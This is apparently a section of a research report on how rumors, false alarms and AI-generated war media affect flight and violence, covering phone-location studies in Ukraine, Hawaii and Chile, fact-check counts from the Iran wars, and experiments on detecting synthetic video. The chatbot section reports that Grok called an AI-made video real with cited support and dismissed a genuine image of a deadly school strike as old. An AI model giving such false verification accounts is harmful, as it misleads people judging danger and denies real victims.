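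Much of the disagreement is about whether the attackers would have found another reason to attack. In Karbi Anglong, Das and Nath would probably have driven home if one man had not lied about them, so the lie caused their deaths even though older fears made it believable. In Muzaffarnagar, at least two other false stories were circulating alongside the video, and anyone who wanted a riot could have used one of those instead. A pretext can still speed up violence, as the canal story probably did. In Rwanda, few killers named the radio as their reason for taking part, but it may have sped up the violence by influencing the men who recruited them.

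Critics of Brass object that his method identifies a riot system by looking back from a riot, so it would miss a town with the same agitators but no riot. Chhotara, Pandey and Khan tested Brass's theory, a theory about friendships and associations across religious lines, and a theory about electoral incentives against Muzaffarnagar, and concluded that none of the three covers the case.

An experiment offers indirect evidence on whether rumors are only a pretext for violence. If they are, showing that a rumor was false should not change what people think of the violence. In *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024) played invented newscasts about mob attacks, modelled on real ones, to 1,800 people in Uttar Pradesh, India, and 1,500 in Punjab, Pakistan. Some newscasts added that journalists had investigated the rumor and found it baseless. This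 correction reduced support for the attackers by 8 to 10% in India and 17 to 19% in Pakistan, and it worked about as well on people who distrusted the minority concerned. But it did not reduce support in India when the accusation was beef smuggling, the most politically charged of the rumors.

For most accusations, people's approval of mob violence depends partly on whether they think the victim was guilty, but for beef smuggling the accusation seems to matter less than which side people are on. However, the respondents were wearing headphones and judging a finished event, and someone who disapproves of a lynching afterwards might still have joined the crowd.

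### Accusations that led to nothing

Indian administrators learn in training that no communal riot takes place without a build-up of rumors. Even if this is true, it is little help in judging how dangerous a rumor is. If false accusations circulated in 300 towns over a year and three of those towns had riots, rumors would have preceded every riot, but 297 of the towns would have had accusations and no riot. Reports of riots would cover only the other three.

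Newspapers reported a few near misses. After the killings in Jharkhand, protesters in Jamshedpur and other cities publicized that the message was fake, and over the following days villagers who caught supposed kidnappers handed them to the police. Alt News reported that villagers near Prayagraj, in Uttar Pradesh, mistook health workers who had come to spray a dengue patient's home for kidnappers. The workers barely escaped, and later explained their visit to the village elders.

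IndiaSpend's state figures suggest that many attacks go unrecorded. Odisha had 15 reported attacks and one death, while Jharkhand had two reported attacks and seven deaths. Crowds in Jharkhand may have been far more lethal, but it is at least as likely that reporters there covered only attacks that killed several people.

To estimate how often an accusation leads to violence, a researcher would need to know where a message circulated as well as where people died. Tracing circulation is difficult on WhatsApp because encryption prevents even the company from reading messages in transit. Police stations could help by logging every kidnapping rumor that reaches them, including those that end without violence, such as when an officer drives the accused stranger to the bus station.

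## Measured movement after true and false alarms

An official alert, unlike a rumor on WhatsApp, goes out at a recorded time to a known area, so researchers with phone data can compare how people moved just before and just after it. Many official alerts turn out to be false, but nobody can tell which ones when they arrive, so researchers can also use the data to study how people respond to false warnings.

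### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied 3,256 air-raid alerts issued between 15 March and the end of September 2022. Each alert went out through a phone app, sirens and social media. They used location data from 17 million devices, about 60% of those in the country, supplied by Veraset, a company that collects the positions phones share with ordinary apps.

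For each alert, the team measured movement minute by minute, from ten minutes before to thirty minutes after:

Response(i, t) = Σ δ(t) + ε(i, t)

Response is how far device i moved in minute t, δ(t) is the average movement in that minute, and ε is everything else. Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply within minutes of them. Hardly anyone could have predicted the exact minute of an alert, so it is reasonable to attribute the change to the alert. In March and April phones also lost altitude, as they would if people were going down to basements and metro stations. Most of this movement was flight to a shelter for about an hour, since half the alerts ended within 60 minutes.

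The distances devices moved after alerts are hard to interpret, so comparisons between periods and places are more informative. On days when the government had also issued special nationwide warnings, devices moved 593 metres more than after similar alerts on other days, an increase of about 50%. That would put the usual response at about 1,200 metres, farther than anyone can run in a minute. Phones report their positions irregularly, so the distance recorded in one minute probably includes movement from earlier minutes.

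By July the response had fallen sharply. The team considered whether people had found better ways to shelter, such as standing behind two interior walls at home. But phones had also stopped losing altitude. People who were away from home or travelling when the alert came also responded less, although they had no interior walls to stand behind.

To test for a false-alarm effect, Van Dijcke and colleagues divided the alerts into two groups by how often recent alerts in the same area had been false. The response fell about equally in both groups. If people were learning to distrust the alerts, it should have fallen less where most had been accurate. The response did fall further where people had spent more hours under alert in the previous three weeks. The team concludes that people were tired of alerts in general, which it calls alert fatigue.

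The test may have missed a false-alarm effect, because it counted an alert as accurate if an attack came anywhere in the area. An alert could cover a whole region, so even an accurate one was a false alarm for nearly everybody who heard it. People in both groups could have learned that their own street was very unlikely to be hit. Long alerts also make people lose more sleep and work, so people could have produced the same results while weighing disruption against risk as carefully as ever.

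The response also weakened with distance from the front. A device 275 km away moved about half as much as one right at the front. The comparison was between places under the same alert, where the team thinks the chance of a strike was similar, so they attribute the difference to how vivid the danger felt rather than to people weighing the risk.

### How many lives the alerts saved

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties if nobody would otherwise have taken shelter, or 1,269 if some people would have. They describe these figures as 45% and 35% of the casualties that occurred, which is about 31% and 26% of the casualties that would have occurred without the alerts. They also estimate that 8 to 15% of the actual casualties would not have happened if people had kept responding as they did in the first two months.

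All these numbers depend on a pattern in the early data, in which casualties were lower when people moved more after an alert. The extra movement plausibly reduced casualties, but other differences between places, such as better air defences, could explain part of the pattern.

More than four years into the war, the decline was still incomplete. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) reports that some Ukrainians rushed to the nearest shelter while others ignored the sirens.

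### The missile that was not coming to Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned people across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) cites a federal investigation which found that an employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack. Because the agency really had sent the alert, checking its source would not have revealed the error. Officials posted a denial on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

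There seems to be no phone-location study of the morning of the Hawaii alert, so the evidence is people's own accounts. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) draws on media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. One person could report several actions, so the answers overlap.

| What people said they did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took some protective action, including phoning others | 136 | 66% |
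| Tried to shelter in the building they were in | 43 | 21% |
| Tried to leave a building to shelter elsewhere | 15 | 7% |
| Left an open space to find shelter | 12 | 6% |
| Checked social media | 26 | 13% |
| Contacted other people to check | 15 | 7% |
| Apparently did not try to check | 64 | 31% |
| Did not know what to do | 18 | 9% |
| Took no action | 16 | 8% |

At most 27 people, or 13%, left where they were to find safety elsewhere. Official advice was to get indoors, and most people were already in a home or a hotel. Seven of the 16 who did nothing thought that nothing could be done. The low number who left fits the view that rumors cause flight when they name a danger people can escape, since people have little chance of escaping a nuclear missile due in minutes.

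These shares are rough and probably too low. Reporters did not ask everybody the same questions, so a person who checked the television but did not mention it is not counted. Reporters also prefer dramatic stories. For example, MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) describes drivers who abandoned their cars and sheltered in a highway tunnel.

A separate survey, *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019), also suggests that most people did not run. Its respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most did not seek shelter immediately and looked for more information first, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Disaster researchers call this milling. Checking helped some people, since 16% of respondents said they had seen and shared a tweet from a member of Congress saying that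 the alert was a mistake. If the missile had been real, checking would have taken up much of the time they had to reach shelter.

### Tsunami sirens on the Washington coast

On the night of 29 November 2026, after two strong earthquakes near Alaska's Aleutian Islands, officials in Washington State sounded tsunami sirens before they had established whether a wave was coming. They soon determined that none was. In Ocean Shores, a coastal town of about 8,000 people, residents packed their cars and drove for higher ground until traffic stopped, according to KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026). One resident had heard of drivers going the wrong way to get out, and another could not make out the announcement that came with the sirens.

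This evidence comes from peacetime, and nobody has published a count of those who left. The residents had no enemy trying to deceive them and no history of hoaxes, so they had less reason to doubt the alarm than people in Beirut. The case still shows that a false alarm can endanger people who respond sensibly, because a packed road is dangerous if the wave is real.

### When people leave without a warning

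An alert also prompts people who never received it to leave. In February 2024, wildfires around Valparaíso in Chile killed 137 people. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used network data from 580,000 devices to track phone connections after the first alert, at 4:45 p.m. on 2 February. Within an hour and a half, the average number of phones connected to a tower fell by 80% from a peak of 50% above normal, reached as people looked for news. Compared with a normal day, the fall was closer to 70%.

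The team measured the change at each tower with an index:

REX = (n − b) / (n + b)

Here n is the number of phones at the tower and b is the number on a normal day. REX is 0 when nothing has changed and −1 when every phone has gone. The average values convert to these approximate percentage falls at the lowest point.

| Income of the area | Towers that received the alert | Towers that did not |
|---|---|---|
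| Low | 93% | 64% |
| Medium | 89% | 72% |
| High | 96% | 90% |

Elejalde and colleagues interpret the last column as people evacuating without being told to. They may have seen the smoke, received the alert from a relative, or watched their neighbors leave, as the threshold and cascade models predict. But a phone also disappears from the data when a tower loses power, which often happens in a large fire. A 90% fall in areas that nobody had warned is so large that some of it is probably due to lost signal.

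The first alert the following day had no visible effect on the overall number of connections. Elejalde and colleagues suggest alert fatigue as the cause, although the earlier alerts had been true and many people had already left.

### How large the false-alarm effect is

The worked example predicts that people will stop responding to alarms once false ones are common enough. Researchers have measured this in few places, and mostly in peacetime.

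Hawaii offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. According to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *State of Hawaii Hurricane Behavioral Survey* (2018), the share of residents with a great deal of confidence in the emergency authorities' decisions about evacuation fell from 58% in 2010 to 28% in December 2018, eleven months after the false missile alert. There was a much smaller fall, from 58% to 48%, in the share who said they would very probably evacuate for a hurricane if told to. If the false alert caused all of that smaller fall, it reduced the share by about a sixth.

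That estimate is probably too high, because the surveys were eight years apart and Hawaii had an unusual number of disasters and near misses in 2018. Only 18% of the households that received the later survey answered it, and they were predicting what they would do. But the questions were about hurricanes, and trust in missile alerts may have fallen further. DeYoung's respondents said they would be more likely to trust a tsunami warning than another missile warning.

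Research on severe weather in the United States has linked false alarms to less protective action and less trust, according to *AWARE* (2025), a paper on software for delivering warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated in 2009 that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher. Deaths are a better measure of the effect than intentions, but places with many false warnings may differ in other ways that affect deaths.

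Other evidence points to no effect. DeYoung reads disaster research as showing that false alarms generally do not make people ignore later ones. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) reports that after an earthquake in Turkey in 2025, getting an alert from Google's Android phone system without feeling any shaking did not make people more likely to call the alert unhelpful. But responding to an earthquake alert takes a few seconds under a table, while leaving town takes hours or days. If people weigh the time and effort involved, false alarms should discourage later responses most where responding is hardest, which would fit both the Turkish and the American findings.

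The authorities can also repair trust after a false official alert in ways that are not possible after a hoax. Hawaii's emergency management agency began requiring two people to send an alert, which gave residents a reason to believe the next one. Nobody can give families in Lebanon a similar assurance about hoax calls.

### What phone data can miss

Phone data are good for detecting small changes in large populations. Tai, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Satellite and Mobile Phone Data Reveal How Violence Affects Seasonal Migration*, analyzed 23.3 billion call records from 11 million subscribers in Afghanistan between 2013 and 2020. They found that daily arrivals in the main poppy-growing districts rose by 2.7% at harvest time, or about 370 extra people in the smallest of these districts. A 2022 study of the same records found that violent events displaced people. Harvest workers, however,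 kept coming even after attacks that killed many.

The records show that people moved but not why. Tai and colleagues had to date each district's harvest from satellite images of its vegetation to identify the harvest workers. Identifying people who fled a false warning would similarly require an independent record of when and where the warning arrived.

Short moves are hard to detect. The Afghan study counted daily movement between districts, so it would have missed Oum Moustafa, who went to relatives a few minutes away and was home by 9:30 a.m. Call records also log a position only when somebody uses the phone. Location data from apps are more detailed, but an alert makes people pick up their phones, and more frequent readings can look like more movement. The drop in altitude in Ukraine suggests real movement, since heavier phone use alone would not lower a phone's altitude.

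The Ukrainian data exclude people without smartphones, who are more likely to be old or poor, and a family of five that shares one phone appears as one person.

War also cuts off movement data when they are most needed. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) reports that the share of Wi-Fi access points in Gaza that researchers could still locate through Apple's positioning service fell to 62% within a week after Israel stopped supplying electricity there in October 2023. Several of those still visible had moved from north to south, but the missing ones may have lost power, been destroyed, or been packed away by people who were moving.

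Satellite images do not depend on the network. In *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to count cars in 1,818 images of 28 Syrian cities, and found changes in car numbers that broadly matched known displacements. But the model detects about two-thirds of the cars, and the images, spread over 14 years, are too few to show a street that emptied overnight and filled again by morning.

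### Forged warnings

None of these studies tracked movement after a warning known to be forged. All the alerts came from the authorities, so researchers knew when each was sent and who should have received it. For hoax calls, only the phone companies have that information. Their records for Lebanon on 21 November 2024 could show which phones received the recorded calls at about 3 a.m., which towers those phones were using, and how many had switched to another tower an hour later.

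Similar villages further away that received no calls would be a better comparison than nearby phones that received none, because church bells, gunshots and neighbors spread the alarm locally. The phone records would also show where individual people hid during a war, so phone companies would have good reason to release only the totals for each tower. Those totals would be enough to estimate how many people fled because of a hoax and how long they stayed away, if they went far enough to reach another tower.

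## Experiments and field reports on AI-generated media in war

Most of the hoaxes and false accusations in the earlier cases did not need AI. People made phone calls, forged letterheads or put new captions on old videos. Generative media could make such reports more dangerous by letting people produce them faster or by making them more believable. These two effects need separate evidence, because a tool can produce many videos quickly without making them convincing.

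### How making a fake became easier

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers spread a roughly one-minute video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Viewers quickly noticed that the accent was wrong and the head and voice were unnatural, according to Michigan Public (2022). The same day, hackers took over a Ukrainian television channel's news ticker and ran a claim that Zelensky had fled Kyiv, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The ticker claim required no AI and was at least as likely to frighten people in the capital. Nobody seems to have reported that either message made people leave.

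DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) found that synthetic voices were uncommon in Russian operations during the first year of the invasion and more common in the second. In one clip, a fake version of Texas governor Greg Abbott's voice took over when the picture cut away from his face. Video generators became able to produce realistic scenes with matching sound only a few months before June 2025, according to Alimardani and Gregory's *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (2025). Alimardani and Gregory work for WITNESS, a human rights group that runs an emergency service for analyzing suspected fakes.

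People who follow AI-generated war media agree that it has become very cheap to make. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Queensland, told BBC Verify's Copeland that work that once needed professional video production now takes minutes. A Ukrainian official in Kherson estimated in Ukrinform's *Russia pushing new fake about Kherson administration “fleeing the city”* that anybody could make many such videos in half an hour. These are impressions, and nobody appears to have published a proper comparison of costs before and after AI tools became available.

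With AI generators, people also no longer need to find old footage that fits. In September 2026 a Ukrainian government centre flagged an AI-made video that Russian accounts said came from the Kharkiv region, according to Objectiv's *Атакують за 90 км від фронту* (2026). When Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison on 23 June 2025, the Israeli foreign minister posted a clip of the gates blowing apart in what looked like a precise strike. Alimardani and Gregory think it was probably AI-made, partly because it contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. The clip was online within an hour of the attack, and the BBC and Sky News shared it.

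AI also makes language less of an obstacle. In the first days of the 2026 war, Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video of the Israeli prime minister addressing Iranians in Farsi, which he does not speak. Spanish fact-checkers found that the voice was synthetic, according to *AI on the frontlines*, an article from EBU Spotlight, a network of European broadcasters. Someone could now forge a warning in a language they do not speak, although most of the hoaxers the Lebanese authorities have identified already spoke the language they needed.

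False reports already spread quickly without AI. Climate Fact Checks' *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* reports that after a debris flow in Nepal on 26 August 2026, the first wrongly captioned video was online by lunchtime the same day, and that most of the fakes were not AI-generated. Reposting an old clip takes seconds, so AI can hardly be faster, but it can supply a picture of a particular street when no suitable old clip exists.

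### Counting fakes in the two Iran wars

Israel and Iran fought for 12 days in June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. Fact-checkers counted different things in the two wars.

The Israeli Internet Association analyzed June 2025 fact-checks from 50 organizations in 23 countries, according to The Jerusalem Post. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) gives 2026 figures from AFP, the French news agency, and The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* gives 2026 figures from an Indian fact-checking team. The New York Times counted only AI fakes, according to The Decoder. Brookings, an American think tank, searched Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write on X posts.

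| Source of the count | Period | Items counted | AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Internet Association | June 2025 | 592 fact-checks | About 20% |
| AFP | 28 February to 1 April 2026 | More than 500 debunks | 20 to 25% |
| The Quint | First 26 days of the 2026 war | Its own fact-checks | Nearly 50% |
| New York Times | First two weeks of the 2026 war | AI fakes only | More than 110 |
| Brookings | Early weeks of the 2026 war | Notes on X | More than 5,000 notes mention AI, 7 to 8% of all notes |

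The number of fakes clearly rose. AFP published 64 of the 592 checks from June 2025, or about five a day. By 1 April 2026 it had published more than 500 in 33 days, or about 15 a day. The association may have missed some of AFP's earlier checks, but probably not the two-thirds that would explain the difference.

Whether AI's share of the fakes rose is much less clear. AI's share in AFP's 2026 figures is close to its share in the association's 2025 figures. The share in The Quint's figures is twice as high, and its team noticed fewer old clips than in earlier wars, but it checks what circulates in India, including AI-made videos of Indian ministers and a well-known television journalist. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and an AI video that still carries a Google watermark is easy to identify as fake.

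The Brookings figure is the least reliable measure of how much AI material there was. Any user can write a note that wrongly calls a real video AI-generated. The search terms also included "bot" and "palm", the name of an old Google model, so the count could have included notes that called an account a bot or discussed the palm of Netanyahu's hand, which became a subject of dispute that month. The trend is more informative than the level. In the months around the 2024 American election, AI came up in about 1.5% of notes.

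In June 2025, more than 70% of the false material was genuine footage from another time or place. Such footage can circulate for years. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* describes a video of a 2015 warehouse explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin that people passed off as an attack in Ukraine in 2022 and as an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv in 2026.

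BBC Verify found that AI fakes about the 2026 war had drawn hundreds of millions of views, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, counted more than a billion views for one network of X accounts that posted AI content. But one person can account for many views, and most of these viewers were probably far from the war. The Iranian government cut off most of the country's internet from 18 June 2025, so the people being bombed were among the least able to watch. X also pays creators for engagement, which rewards fake footage of exploding skyscrapers more than forged evacuation notices.

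Corrections were slow. An AI-made video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower collapsing had 10 million views after 20 hours without a Community Note. By the time one appeared a few hours later, the video had passed 12 million views and most of its audience had already seen it. No published average seems to exist for how long it took to debunk a fake in either war. A correction within a day would be soon enough to expose a notice like the forged one in Kharkiv, which gave people more than two weeks to act, but too late for a family in Beirut with ten minutes.

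### Whether people can tell

Several recent experiments have asked people to tell real material from synthetic. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used videos of everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, which were among the best generators at the time of the test in November 2025. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared several ways of making AI video. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested people on deliberately difficult pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested US government analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson.

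| Experiment | People | Material each person judged | Correct (guessing would give 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 American adults | 18 silent videos | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 adults with no professional background in AI or video | 36 silent clips | 60% |
| Pavão | 165 web users | 20 images a session | 54% |
| Kamali and colleagues | 32 intelligence analysts | 80 images | 72% before the lesson, 81% after |

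The analysts' higher score is not good evidence that expertise helps. They had unlimited time, whereas Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average. The analysts also took the test in 2024, with pictures from older generators. The lesson improved the analysts' accuracy mostly on real photographs, by about 14 percentage points, although the uncertainty range runs from almost nothing to 28 points. Training in earlier studies tended to make people suspicious of everything, so this result is encouraging, though small.

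In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, people recognized 79% of the AI clips that animated a still picture but only 43% of those generated from a written description, which is worse than chance. The exact figures would probably change with a different set, because there were only six clips of each kind and designers had picked the best ones. Viewers also mistook about half of the real clips of natural scenery for AI.

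In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers labeled 36% of the real clips and 57% of the AI clips as AI, which works out to about 47% of everything they saw. These averages suggest that people do not lean toward assuming that a clip is synthetic, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that they do.

Xue and colleagues measured this tendency separately from skill. If H is the share of AI videos that a person correctly calls AI, F is the share of real videos that the person wrongly calls AI, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, then:

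d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Participants' average skill at telling AI-generated videos from human-made ones was d′ = 0.66, where 0 means guessing. They had almost no average bias toward either answer (c = 0.02, where a positive number means a preference for "human-made"). On average, they predicted their own scores correctly but overrated themselves compared with others. Those who were overconfident about particular videos were more willing to share them and more inclined to think a clip was human-made. This is a correlation, and the average willingness to share was low, at 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 7.

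When fakes are rare, a viewer who is 62.5% accurate on both real and AI-made footage will dismiss more real clips than fakes. Suppose someone sees 100 clips of a war, 10 of them AI-made. With the average participant's accuracy, they would correctly label about 6 of the 10 fakes as AI and wrongly label about 34 of the 90 real clips the same way, so about 34 of the 40 clips they dismissed would be genuine. Someone who knew that fakes were rare would dismiss fewer clips, but someone who had heard that the internet is full of them might dismiss more.

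Older results do not show a steady decline in people's ability to spot fakes. Sarfraz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Korshunov and Marcel in which good face-swap videos fooled people 75.5% of the time, and work by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners took cloned voices for the real person about 80% of the time. The voice result may matter mainly for hoax calls that imitate a voice the listener knows, such as a president's. People in Lebanon who received a call from an unnamed officer had no real voice to compare it with, so a human stranger would have been just as convincing.

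These experiments all tested whether people could recognize synthetic media, which is different from recognizing false claims. A viewer who correctly judged footage of the Tianjin explosion to be real could still wrongly believe that it showed Tel Aviv. Perfect detection of AI would have caught only about a fifth of the false material in June 2025. The participants also knew that they were looking for fakes, and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the fact-checking site Indicator, argues in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that people scrolling quickly take in an impression without examining it. That would make accuracy worse outside the laboratory, although people deciding whether to flee would presumably look more carefully.

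### Fabricated satellite images

Aerial and satellite images have particular authority in war because few people can check them and investigators rely on them. In 2024, a satellite image with a circle drawn on it led families in Haret Hreik to leave their homes.

During the 2026 war, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after images purporting to show an American radar destroyed in Qatar. Dawn reported that researchers found the image was a Google Earth picture, taken the previous year, of a base in Bahrain that had been altered with AI. The same cars were in the same places in both pictures. Another fake image showed an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground as a decoy, and its coordinates were gibberish. Accounts posing as independent investigators now also post such fakes.

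A satellite company can refute a fake image if it has its own picture of the same place. When images spread that showed the terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, the company Vantor compared them with its own imagery and found that the fire had not happened. But satellite companies restricted their pictures of the Middle East during the 2026 war. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual investigations at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that this significantly delayed verification.

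In July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated aerial scenes from written descriptions. Researchers immediately used it to place fake bomb craters, nuclear sites and columns of refugees at real coordinates, and Google withdrew it after a day, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) also reports a worry that governments will find it easier to call real satellite pictures fake.

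The refugee columns are the most relevant to flight. In the threshold and cascade models, people leave because they see others leaving, and a fake can now show them that. In June 2025, 14% of the false items showed public panic, including crowds fleeing city centres, but nobody has reported that anyone fled after seeing one. People in the city shown could usually check by looking outside, so a fake crowd would probably work better on people in a village some distance away, or on relatives abroad who then phone home.

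### Asking a chatbot to check

Many X users in 2026 asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, whether footage was genuine. Grok wrongly identified an AI-made video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real and cited Newsweek and Reuters as support, according to TechBriefly's (2026) summary of BBC Verify. It also flagged real videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, as Brookings noted.

The most harmful error concerned a school in Minab, in southern Iran, where a strike on the first day of the war killed about 170 people, most of them children. When users asked about a genuine picture of the destruction, Grok answered for hours that it was old. EBU Spotlight describes claims that the picture came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Grok called the news reports a hoax while accepting posts from accounts that offered no evidence.

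In other cases Grok was right. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, its Persian-language fact-checking service. There were three on 27 February, 147 on the 28th and 214 on 1 March, and by 8 April Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. Many replies correctly relied on Factnameh's work tracing the Minab footage to the school. ASL19 did not count how many replies were right or wrong, and it looked only at replies where Grok had found a fact-check to cite. Nobody seems to have measured how often Grok was wrong overall.

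Chatbots do better once professionals have published a fact-check, but often none exists in the first hours, which suggests that chatbots are least useful when people most need them. Searching the web may not be much safer, since Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that looking up a false story can make people believe it more.

Dedicated detection software has similar problems. One tool rated a genuine video of Netanyahu in a coffee shop 96.9% likely to be AI, while others judged it real. In June 2025, Iranian state media showed a clip of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike certainly happened, but some of the specialists whom WITNESS consulted found signs of AI in the video. BBC Verify and the forensic scientist Hany Farid found nothing conclusive. Residents cannot be expected to settle such questions when experts with days to examine a video are unable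 to.

### Has AI-made media caused a population to flee?

Nobody appears to have documented a case of AI-generated media causing people to flee a conflict zone. There are several candidates, but each has a different gap in its evidence.

The clearest attempt to cause flight with fabricated media came on 5 June 2023, when hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on Russian radio and television that announced a Ukrainian invasion and told people in the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions to evacuate deeper into Russia. The Moscow Times (2023) describes the voice as probably synthetic, and DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023) calls the broadcast a deepfake. It closely resembles Britain's false announcements on German frequencies in 1945. The television channel Mir lost control of its signal from 12:41 to 13:18, according to Euromaidan Press' *Hackers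 air Putin deepfakes on Russian TV, radio ahead of Ukraine’s counteroffensive*, and officials quickly called the message a hoax.

No report describes anyone leaving because of the hacked broadcast. The hacked radio stations were in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, and only Belgorod was also among the three regions told to evacuate. National Herald notes that people had already been evacuating border areas in the preceding days because of shelling, so anyone on the road that afternoon had another good reason to leave.

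A Telegram channel posted an AI double of Oleksandr Prokudin, the head of the Kherson region's military administration, announcing that Ukrainian troops were withdrawing from the city of Kherson. MOST, a local news site, identified the fake. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, warned that it could cause panic and traffic jams but did not report that either occurred. People still living in Kherson had long been under fire and, like those in Kharkiv in 2024, had presumably heard many announcements that their city was about to fall.

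The evidence of flight is far better in Syria, where families left Jaramana and Ashrafiyat Sahnaya after the recording that insulted the Prophet Muhammad, but the evidence that AI produced the recording is weak. Jaramana's Druze authority said the Interior Ministry had confirmed that the recording was fabricated, according to North Press' *Druze religious authority condemns armed attack in southern Damascus*, but a human impersonator could also have fabricated it. If a forensic laboratory shows that a model produced the recording, this would become the best case of AI-made media indirectly causing displacement.

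The best evidence that an AI-generated image changed what people physically did comes from peacetime England. Kamali and colleagues recount that after a minor earthquake in December 2025, somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Nobody fled, but the railway's managers, like the Lebanese officials who emptied buildings over calls they doubted, acted before they knew whether the threat was real.

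Dubai in March 2026 is weak evidence that AI-generated media cause people to flee. AI videos of the Burj Khalifa in flames spread widely while foreigners were trying to leave. But Iranian fire had hit an airport terminal, tourists were sheltering in hotel garages, and European governments were arranging evacuation flights. Someone who left because of the videos would probably have left anyway.

Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, write that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated in Tehran in June 2025 alongside real ones. This is the closest match to an AI-generated hoax warning in a city people were leaving, but the essay does not describe any particular alert or anyone who left because of one. The Israeli military had told large parts of the city to evacuate and was bombing it, which is enough to explain most departures.

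The record might be empty for two reasons. First, AI may add little to a hoax warning. Residents of Beirut believed threatening calls because real strikes had followed real calls, and AI cannot add to that credibility. Second, AI-generated hoaxes may go undetected. Fact-checkers mostly see public posts, while hoax calls and texts go privately to phones. Only 2% of the false items from June 2025 impersonated official bodies. A call usually leaves no recording, so even a careful reporter could not tell whether the voice was synthetic.

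The lack of recorded cases is therefore fairly good evidence that public AI videos have not caused mass flight. Hundreds of fact-checkers and journalists were looking for harm from AI fakes in 2026, and a town that emptied because of one would have been a major story. The lack of cases is weak evidence about private messages, where a synthetic voice may already have emptied an apartment building without anyone knowing.

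### True warnings and true footage dismissed as fake

The reports from Tehran are the strongest sign that doubt has kept people from fleeing. Alimardani and Rigot write that in June 2025 many Iranians distrusted Israeli evacuation warnings by default. After decades of official lies, some thought the government was inventing or exaggerating the deaths. Some warnings were vague or inaccurate, and some came in the middle of the night, when people were asleep and had no internet.

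One resident of Tehran's Sattar Khan neighborhood, who stayed when others left, exchanged messages with WITNESS during the war. On 21 June, after some connectivity returned, he wrote that Israel had "nothing to do with us", although he said a bomb had just mistakenly hit a house near a militia building. Days earlier, an Israeli strike in the same neighborhood had killed Parnia Abbasi, a 23-year-old poet, and her family. By 25 June, the US-based group HRANA had counted at least 417 civilians killed across Iran.

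Alimardani and Gregory attribute the man's confidence to state news, which played down the bombing and urged people to carry on as normal, and to Israeli messages about precision strikes, rather than to AI. He is also only one person, whom a human rights group happened to know. His case is good evidence that false reassurance can keep someone in a dangerous place, but it doesn't show anything about deepfakes.

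The worked example of the family and the warning shows that doubt could keep people at home in different ways. If the family thinks the government is exaggerating the danger, it might put the daily chance of attack at 0.5% instead of 2%. A warning then means a 9% chance of attack, just below the break-even point, instead of 29%, and the family stays even if there are no fakes. To have the same result, AI-made alerts would have to make hoaxes much more common, or convince people that hoaxes had become so.

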